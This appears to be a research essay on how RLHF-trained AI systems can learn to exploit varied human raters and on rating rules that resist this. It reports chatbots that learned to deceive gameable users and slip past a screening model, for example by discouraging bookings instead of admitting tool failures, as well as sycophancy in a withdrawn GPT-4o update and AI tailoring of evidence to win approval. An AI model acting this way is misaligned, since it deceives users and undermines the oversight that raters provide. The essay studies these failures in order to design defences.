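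In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the screen were much less harmful than the average output, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases. In the booking setting, the screen stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The screening model missed much of this, although it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception.

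A veto effectively adds a second rater who must also approve. It blocks whatever that rater recognises as harmful but leaves the reward for everything else in place, so the chatbot moved toward tactics that satisfied both raters.

The other remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up three quarters of the total, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The chatbots' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity sometimes improved, which would make the problem harder to notice. With 2% of users gameable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on those tests, because they average over ordinary prompts, on which it behaved well.

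### What simulated users can and cannot show

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce targeted behaviour even when nobody tells the chatbot to look for gullible people. The chatbot needed only feedback that differed between groups and some clue to which group it faced.

These experiments can't show how common such feedback is, because the researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users' instructions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that reliably turn out well. They argue that a small share of real users probably does reward harmful answers, and that this is enough.

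The simulated ratings were also less noisy than real ones. The researchers scored every conversation by averaging over the ratings the user model might have given, whereas real users rarely click the rating buttons and can be inconsistent, as some PRISM participants were. I expect sparse, inconsistent ratings to slow the discovery of a 2% group considerably, though the experiments don't test this.

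Williams and colleagues did not run a trial with real users, citing cost and ethics. They point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. That study tested real people, but it concerns deception that works on raters generally rather than deception tailored to particular raters.

Paid raters should be harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues note, the AI usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses common across the pool. This is the situation when one rater is assigned at random. The exception is a project in which raters chat with the model before judging it.

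### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Thumbs-up data from real users contributed to a public failure in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

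OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The post adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

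Tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead based on the user data.

OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and it gives no figures. The company made several changes at once, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The account also doesn't break results down by type of user, so it can't show whether particular groups drove the change.

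### Flattery for most users, targeting for a few

The GPT-4o episode is better evidence about broad appeal than about tailoring. Flattery pleases many people, so it raises the average rating and does well in a trial that compares averages. An AI can learn to flatter without information about any individual. But because flattery reaches nearly everyone, someone soon complains, and OpenAI reversed the update within days.

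The kind of targeting Williams and colleagues produced barely changes the average, so a trial would not reward it much or reveal it. Most users would never encounter the behaviour, and only someone who looked at the answers given to the affected group would see it.

Agreeing with a user's stated opinion falls somewhere between the two. The single habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe produces opposite answers for users with opposite views. In the political setting, the chatbot inferred each user's opinion from the wording of her question. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. This kind of tailoring takes very little effort, but it requires the rater's view to be visible in the prompt, so a rater who judges answers to someone else's question is safer from it.

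### How much personal information adds

The largest tests of personalised persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average agreement afterwards and that of a control group.

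The models received personal information in three ways. Some were given the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others were fine-tuned on conversations that included these details along with facts such as age, party and ideology. In the third method, a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion used the personal details to choose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies. This method resembles approval training, with or without knowledge of the rater.

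| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Replies chosen by a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The 95% interval for the effect of personal information runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so the effect is probably real, but it never exceeded one point under any method. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible achieved 8.34 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so a participant's profile added about as much as one and a half more claims.

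This comparison probably understates the total effect of tailoring, because every model, with or without a profile, could read and respond to what the participant wrote. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Some of that advantage may come from answering a person's objections, and some from seven turns containing more material than one message. The experiments don't separate the two.

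An earlier, smaller study was more alarming. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either a human or GPT-4, which in some debates received personal information about its opponent. When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that its opponent would come to agree with it more were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without it, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

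For the relevant comparison, between the two versions of GPT-4, the article originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and a new value of P = 0.07. Personal information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128%. Setting ties aside, the personalised version would be more persuasive about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%. Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to small groups. Their results are compatible with both the small effect in the larger experiments and a much bigger one.

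Other work gives mixed evidence on tailoring. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In the paper's own experiment, three older models answered posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models tended to match the social tone of each post, though they had no profile of its writer. They also expressed trust in nearly every message, often by opening with a phrase of understanding, a habit that was not tailored to the reader. Crowdworkers judged the models' arguments more likely than human ones to change the writer's view in 83% of cases. However, they were guessing at the writers' reactions, which the experiment did not measure.

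### Volume as a substitute for tailoring

If personal information adds so little, something else must make these systems persuasive, and Hackenburg's later work points to the amount of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6.

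The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

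Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims persuades more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The explanation most relevant to a varied pool is that with more claims, each person is more likely to meet one that persuades them. An AI that addresses every common doubt doesn't need to know which doubt a particular rater has.

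In the example of misquoted and outdated sources, an honest AI could supply only one of the two proofs with a wrong answer, and it had to choose proofs to suit the panel. Suppose instead that the AI could attach both proofs to every answer, one of them false whenever the answer was wrong, and that the raters believed both. Every rater would then approve every answer, whichever error she suspected, and the AI would not need to know anything about the panel. If the raters understood what the AI was doing, they would ignore the proofs and go by their priors, and the panel would reject every answer.

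The experiments suggest that people don't discount what a persuader tells them by much. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to fabricate became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

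These results may not apply directly to rating. The participants were discussing political opinions and had not been hired to check claims. A rater instructed to verify sources may do so, although checking 37 claims would take her a long time. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. That is reassuring for politics but not for training, because a rater records her label minutes after reading the answer.

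### What a small gain from personalisation implies for the models

Taken at face value, a gain of under half a point would mean that knowing a rater's type does little to help an AI. Its approval in the standard pool would stay near 50%, and the pool's variety would keep most of its protective effect.

The experiments measured opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, which weakens that conclusion. In the models, knowing a rater's type helps mainly because a yes-or-no verdict flips at a threshold. Suppose the raters in the standard pool instead reported how likely they thought an answer was to be correct. In an original calculation, an AI with one policy for everyone could then reach an average score of about 0.35. An AI that knew each rater's type could reach 0.39 by showing the lenient rater nothing and the sceptical rater the truth. The gain from knowing types shrinks from 22 points to about 4,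 so a small effect on a scale from 0 to 100 is partly what the theory predicts.

The 2026 experiments give a rough estimate of how changes in ratings relate to changes in the side people support. Among people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human. Overall, the AI's conversion rate among opponents was 16.5 percentage points higher, while its lead on the 100-point rating scale was 4 to 8 points. If the same ratio held for personal information, its 0.43-point effect on the scale would correspond to one or two percentage points more conversions, still far from 22.

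But the profiles in these experiments recorded traits such as age and party membership, which don't define rater types in the models' sense. They are weak guides to a person's prior or standard of proof, just as demographic traits predicted little about raters' safety judgments. A participant's initial rating is closer to a prior, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders varied with it. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, although the second group also had less room to move. Tailoring in the models' sense would mean using this kind of information to choose different evidence, and a language model given a participant's rating might not use it effectively.

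Training could teach a model to tailor its arguments. The simulated users' favourite colours didn't help predict what would persuade them until feedback made them informative. Of the personalisation methods in the 2025 experiments, the one using a reward model was closest to this kind of training, and its gain was also below one point. But it only chose among a dozen or so replies that the model had already written, whereas repeated training changes what the model writes. For now I would treat the small gain from personalisation as good evidence about giving a persuader someone's profile, and as weaker evidence about a system that has trained for many rounds against the same kinds of people.

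### Experiments with one listener, models with a panel

The persuasion experiments all had one person talk with one persuader and then averaged the changes in opinion. None had several people vote on the same answer, so they didn't directly test coalitions or whether private evidence can get a wrong answer approved by two votes to one. Applying their results to human panels depends on the theory and on assumptions about how raters vote.

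Williams and colleagues trained on a mixed population of users and reported behaviour separately for each group. But the users were simulated, each judged its own conversation, and the study measured harmful behaviour rather than approval of wrong answers.

In a closer test, researchers would ask human raters how likely an answer was to be correct before showing them the evidence, train a model against the whole pool, and then count the wrong answers each group approved. In the standard pool, all three groups should approve the same share of wrong answers if the AI cannot tell raters apart. If it can, the lenient and middle raters should approve far more of them than the sceptical raters. The average approval rate could look good in either case, so the developer would have to record who gave each label.

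## Aggregation rules that demand better evidence

Under majority rule, the standard panel passes half the wrong answers, because the AI only has to convince the middle rater. If an answer needs all three votes, the AI has to convince the sceptical rater, and at most a quarter of the wrong answers pass. The developer gets this improvement without hiring or training raters. Figures below without a named source are original calculations, not published results.

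### Which rule the voters would choose

Alonso and Câmara ask which k-vote rule voters would pick if they knew a politician would tailor her evidence to it. A higher k forces her to provide more informative evidence, but it can block proposals that many voters would have liked.

Their first result is that if a group with an odd number of voters, three or more, would reject the proposal by simple majority without seeing evidence, most of its members like unanimity at least as much as simple majority. This follows from their finding that evidence makes no voter worse off under unanimity, and makes most voters no better off under simple majority.

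A stronger result holds if the voters rank the possible states in the same order. With the politician's best evidence, proposals better than some cutoff state then always pass and worse ones always fail. A higher k raises the cutoff, which benefits a voter as long as she would reject the proposal at the cutoff if she knew the truth. Each voter therefore has a favourite k and likes rules less the further they are from it in either direction. So most voters weakly prefer any supermajority rule to simple majority, again if they would have rejected the proposal without evidence.

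If the voters also agree about which states deserve approval, the cutoff is always a state they would all reject, because the politician never gives up a proposal that everyone would approve. Every voter therefore weakly prefers requiring k + 1 votes to requiring k, and unanimity is best for all of them.

The standard panel meets both conditions. The table uses the rescaled cutoffs of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. A rater with cutoff r gains 1 − r from each correct answer that passes and loses r from each wrong answer that passes.

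| Votes needed | Wrong answers that pass | Lenient rater's average payoff | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0 | −1/9 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |

Even the lenient rater, who would approve everything if she were alone, does best when the sceptical rater has a veto.

The raters in the example of misquoted and outdated sources don't meet the first condition, because A thinks misquotation is the bigger danger and B thinks outdated sources are. Unanimity still helps all three. A single proof is no longer enough for an answer to pass, so the AI goes back to the general endorsement, and two thirds of the wrong answers pass instead of all of them. If each rater counts +1 for a correct answer that passes and −1 for a wrong one, using her own prior, the scores for A and B rise from −0.20 to 0, and C's rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

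### When a stricter rule blocks good answers

The second condition fails if raters disagree about what makes an answer good enough. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers are very good, 30 are adequate and 40 are wrong. Rater S thinks an adequate answer does more harm than good, while L and M are glad to have it.

| | Very good | Adequate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L's payoff from approval | +3 | +2 | −1 |
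| M's payoff from approval | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| S's payoff from approval | +2 | −6 | −7 |
| Pass by majority | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pass by unanimity | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring unanimity blocks every wrong answer but also 20 adequate ones. M's total rises from 0 to 70 and S's from −330 to 0, while L's falls from 120 to 110. Two of the three raters therefore gain, as the theorem requires.

Unanimity therefore suits a rating project better when its raters judge whether an answer is true than when they judge tone or style. Alonso and Câmara suggest that voters can set different rules for different recurring topics, and a developer could likewise use different rules for medical questions and film trivia.

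Voters can't get the benefit of a stricter rule by promising to reject weak evidence. Once a fairly good test result comes in, the majority prefers to approve, so it breaks the promise. A developer has less trouble because the rule is written in code that raters don't control. But the developer has to count a failed vote as a rejection. If the project drops answers on which raters disagree, the AI misses out on a reward when the sceptical rater objects but isn't penalized.

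### One stubborn or careless rater

A sceptical rater improves the evidence only if some evidence could convince her. Suppose the best check available passes every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. A rater whose prior that an answer is correct is 1/5 needs a ratio of 4, so the check can convince her and her vote is useful. A rater with a prior below 1/11 rejects everything, and under unanimity so does the panel. The panel is then right two thirds of the time if one answer in three is correct, which is no worse than under majority rule, but only 20% of the time if four answers in five are correct.

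Requiring three votes out of four is a compromise. With a lenient, a middle, a sceptical and a stubborn rater, the AI still has to convince the sceptical one, and a quarter of the wrong answers pass. If a second lenient rater replaces the stubborn one, the AI can ignore the sceptical rater, and half the wrong answers pass.

Carelessness does damage more gradually. Suppose each rater on the standard panel mistakenly rejects 10% of the answers she meant to approve.

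| Rule | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 81% | 41% | 67% |
| Three of three | 73% | 18% | 79% |
| Eleven of eleven, including a sceptic | 31% | 8% | 72% |

Unanimity among three is still the better rule, but with eleven raters most correct answers fail because someone slipped.

Requiring unanimity also makes rare sceptics matter. In the pool that is 80% middle, 10% lenient and 10% sceptical, an AI facing one random rater ignores the sceptics, and 45% of wrong answers win approval. Under a majority vote of three raters, 49% do. If all three must approve, evidence fitted to the middle rater succeeds only 73% of the time, because more than a quarter of panels include a sceptic. Evidence that convinces everyone then gives the AI a slightly higher overall pass rate, 50% against 48.6%, and the share of wrong answers that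 pass drops to 25%. This protection doesn't fade as the panel grows, unlike the protection that a small random panel gives under majority rule.

### Agreement across camps: how Community Notes works

In some systems, the result depends on who agrees as well as how many. The largest is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging.

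Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's name at the time, describe the method. The algorithm predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. If they fall on the same side, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The algorithm learns all the numbers from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values.

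The algorithm penalizes the intercepts (μ, iᵤ and iₙ) five times more heavily than the viewpoint numbers, so when only one side likes a note, it attributes the approval to shared viewpoint. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), a note that both sides like is best explained by a high iₙ and a small fₙ. In the 2022 version, the algorithm made a note public if iₙ was at least 0.40 and marked it not helpful if iₙ was −0.08 or below.

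A small calculation with ten raters illustrates this. Each rater has a known viewpoint of +1 or −1, and the expected rating is 0.5 before anything is known about the note.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note intercept iₙ | Viewpoint fₙ | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 | no |
| Nine on one side helpful, one on the other not | 90% | 0.00 | 0.50 | no |
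| Nine on one side and one on the other, all helpful | 100% | 0.48 | 0.02 | yes |

An earlier version of the system required 84% helpful ratings, and all three notes would have met that standard. When the two camps supply equal numbers of raters, the intercept is roughly the average of their approval rates minus 0.5. A note therefore needs average approval of about 90%, which is close to requiring unanimity across the camps.

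Under such a rule, an AI does best by choosing evidence that both camps accept. Suppose type A raters form one camp, type B raters form the other, and type C raters fall in between. A proof that the quotation matches persuades A and C but not B, which gives an intercept of about 0.17, so it fails. The general endorsement persuades all three types. The AI therefore chooses the endorsement, as it would under a unanimity rule, and two thirds of the wrong answers still pass, because a note can appeal to both camps without being true.

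### What the notes achieve, and what one line leaves out

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who had not taken part in the programme. In a survey of 7,387 people, those who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten points. The team used this same survey to choose its algorithm, so these comparisons probably overstate the bridging algorithm's advantage. A later survey of 15,935 people found a 26% reduction for the bridging notes and didn't retest the 84% rule. In live experiments, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

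A viewpoint line can only represent disagreements that fall along it. In 2022 the team kept one line because a second barely improved predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second line now improves predictions. The first line separates left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions.

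Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also near the middle of the second dimension and 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. The furthest notes had low intercepts in both the one-dimensional and the two-dimensional model, so some may have been less helpful.

A division among raters that the model misses affects an AI's choice of evidence most when one side is small. Suppose type B raters are 5% of the pool and are the only ones who reject a certain proof. If the model represents them as a group, the proof gets an intercept near 0. If it represents them as scattered individuals, the intercept is about 0.45, and the AI can ignore them.

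The 2022 system also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. This filter and a check on the notes people had written themselves removed about half of all raters. Like the agreement checks in rating projects, such a filter can remove sceptics.

### Attempts to game the system

A rule that requires support from both camps lets a determined minority block a note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated coordinated raters who marked down helpful notes of one leaning. When these raters made up about 20% of the pool, none of the targeted notes were published, and other notes were unaffected.

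Real campaigns to sway ratings have also occurred. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that X published about three hours after someone proposed it. The owner of the account that the note corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its published status. The timing suggests the campaign worked but doesn't prove it. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals on that channel and a second one.

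### AI-written notes since 2025

On 1 July 2025, X announced that outside developers could build AI note writers. It hoped that ratings would help to improve them in "a powerful feedback loop", as quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) had proposed the same arrangement. Humans still decide which notes appear, so the programme is a large public example of an AI that learns from a divided pool under a bridging rule.

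*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI writers on Community Notes, which began on 2 September 2025. A new writer must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit then depends on how raters judge its notes. A net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

The biggest writer is the Community Writer, which the team built at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. Its training and operation depend on rater approval at almost every step:

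- One of its two writing models learned from what people had previously found helpful.
- Each model can draft three notes, and a program that predicts rater reactions picks the best.
- Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.
- After submission, a deletion model checks the ratings every 60 seconds, sorted into three groups by the raters' viewpoint. It can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings.
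- The writer can try again one hour and three hours later with a revised note.

In the persuasion model's terms, the notes are public signals, so the AI can't tell each camp something different. But it does learn which camp objected, and it can influence who rates its notes by choosing which posts to write about. Wojcik and colleagues found that people mostly rate notes they come across in ordinary use, so many of a note's raters come from the post's audience.

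Second attempts could weaken the rule a lot. A proof that wins 74% of random panels would have a 98% chance of winning at least one of three independent tries. The Community Writer has gained little from second attempts so far. Its revised notes reached Helpful status on only 78 posts in four weeks, about 2% of its total, because another model blocks revisions that differ too little from the original.

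Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, views and speed. They don't independently check whether the AI's notes are accurate, so we can't tell from their results whether the notes succeed because of better research or better-chosen evidence. They cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study dates from 2024, before AI writers arrived. They also work for the company, so they have a stake in a good result.

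An outside test was less favourable. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.07% of notes from a language model reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The AI's notes came later and collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises, so the gap may be a poor measure of quality.

X is also testing collaborative notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a language model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model updates it. The model can therefore get each camp's doubts before it settles on its evidence. This should improve the note if the model answers those doubts, but not if it only finds wording that stops people from raising them.

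### Rewards that record disagreement

Developers can also keep the disagreement inside the reward model. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, does this by giving each answer a spread of scores instead of a single one. One version learns a mean m and a standard deviation s for every answer, and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((mₐ − m_b)/√(sₐ² + s_b²))

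where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When raters keep contradicting each other about an answer, the model fits their choices best with a large s. A second version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

A developer can then train the AI on a low percentile of the reward distribution instead of the mean, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call risk-averse optimisation. At the 1st percentile of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the reward is m − 2.33s, so an answer that divides raters loses a lot of reward.

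They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
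|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain comes from using the low percentile, since without it both new versions did worse than the ordinary model. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on them would resist jailbreaks. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, and it may be easier to detect than disagreement caused by different priors.

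Under such a reward, an AI does best with evidence that no rater dislikes, which can mean no evidence at all. In the earlier example, ten raters valued a full derivation at 10 or 0, a citation at 3 or 1, and no support at 2. The lowest values are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so the AI offers no support. If the developer uses the second-lowest rater instead, the citation scores highest, at 3. The choice of percentile therefore matters in the way k does in a vote, except that a vote in which a sceptic has a veto never rewards an AI for offering no evidence.

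The method also depends on raters' disagreement showing up in their labels. The lenient, middle and sceptical raters all make the same choice between two answers they consider equally likely beforehand, so the model would record perfect agreement and a low percentile would add no protection. Type A and type B raters choose differently when they see a single proof, so in that case the method would favour the general endorsement.

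Xu and colleagues go further by predicting each rater's judgment. Their model passes a text and the rater's identity and demographic traits to a few specialised sub-networks. It did best on toxicity ratings, where it outperformed every competing model in every demographic group. It performed poorly on safety ratings, where demographics predict little.

With such a model, a developer could simulate any panel and apply any voting rule to it. The AI's optimal policy would then be to select evidence that suits that rule and exploits the model's errors. An AI could also use the model's individual predictions to work out which raters it must persuade to win, so the developer should not give it access to them.

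### Rewarding the least satisfied group

Max-min approaches to RLHF reward the AI according to the group of raters that likes its answers least. One method fits a separate reward model to each group's labels and trains the AI to raise the lowest score. In the standard pool, the sceptical raters always have the lowest approval rate, so the AI chooses evidence to persuade them, and a quarter of the wrong answers pass. With types A and B, the AI uses the general endorsement.

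The effect of a max-min rule depends on whether the developer takes the minimum across raters for each answer or after averaging each rater's approval over all answers. In Alonso and Câmara's example with three voters, no belief satisfies all three at once, so taking the minimum for each proposal would give the politician nothing. But if the politician uses a test that rules out one false state, each voter approves two thirds of the time, and the minimum of their average approval rates is therefore also two thirds. Taking the minimum after averaging rewards a policy that leaves every voter worse off.

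Max-min also requires the developer to define the groups. If they are based on age or party, a group may contain both lenient and sceptical raters, and the AI can satisfy the group by convincing the lenient ones. Groups based on raters' priors would be more relevant.

### Choosing raters and hiding them from the AI

A developer who wants to keep averaging votes can change who votes. Suppose a share s of the pool are strict raters who need evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, and almost everyone else accepts evidence fitted to the middle rater. With a base rate of 1/3, the AI gains by convincing the strict raters when s is greater than 1/2 − 1/L.

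| Strict raters' prior | Ratio they need | Share of the pool required | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 17% | 1/3 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 25% | 1/4 |
| 1/11 | 10 | 40% | 1/10 |

Stricter raters yield better evidence only if the developer recruits more of them or gives their votes more weight. If sceptics are 10% of the pool, the developer has to count each of their votes three times to give them a quarter of the total.

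Weights of that size also magnify the effects of a rater's bad judgment or bad faith. Before giving a rater such a large weight, a developer could mix in some answers whose correctness is already known and check that she approves the correct, well-supported ones. This would help distinguish a useful sceptic, who is persuaded by strong evidence, from a rater who rejects everything.

Hiding the raters from the AI costs less. In the evenly mixed standard pool, it cuts the share of wrong answers approved from 58% to 25%. The developer can draw the rater after the AI has answered, and can exclude the person who asked the question. Deleting personal details from the prompt also helps, though Williams and colleagues' favourite-colour experiment suggests that some clues will remain. Hiding raters gives little protection when a fixed panel decides by majority vote, because an AI can learn from rewards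 alone which pattern of evidence wins a majority.

### Fairness and minority vetoes

A veto gives a single rater more power than everyone who disagrees with her. This is less unfair on questions of fact, because her rejection doesn't make an answer false and good enough evidence wins her vote. The veto then mainly raises the quality of evidence the AI has to supply. On questions of value, there may be no evidence that would change her vote, and the veto imposes her preference. Majority rule is easier to defend when a project gives raters authority to decide on behalf of a community, as in Coyne's third purpose for labels.

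Stubborn voters and organised groups can abuse a veto even on factual questions. Requiring slightly less than unanimity and drawing raters at random both limit this, but neither works well against a group that makes up 20% of the pool. About half of all three-person panels would include at least one member of the group, and under unanimity a single member can block an answer.

These rules may also block truths that one camp dislikes. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries which found that Community Notes leaves too much polarising content uncorrected around elections. An AI trained under a similar rule would learn to avoid contested facts or to state them so vaguely that nobody objects. For claims that an expert or a program can check, a developer can avoid this problem by rewarding correctness directly and using raters' votes only for everything else.

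People who never join the pool have no veto. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of Community Notes raters cast most of the ratings, and that X publishes a smaller share of notes in small languages because those notes attract fewer raters. Only 7.76% of Greek notes were published, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so they recommend recruiting more raters in the least-served languages.
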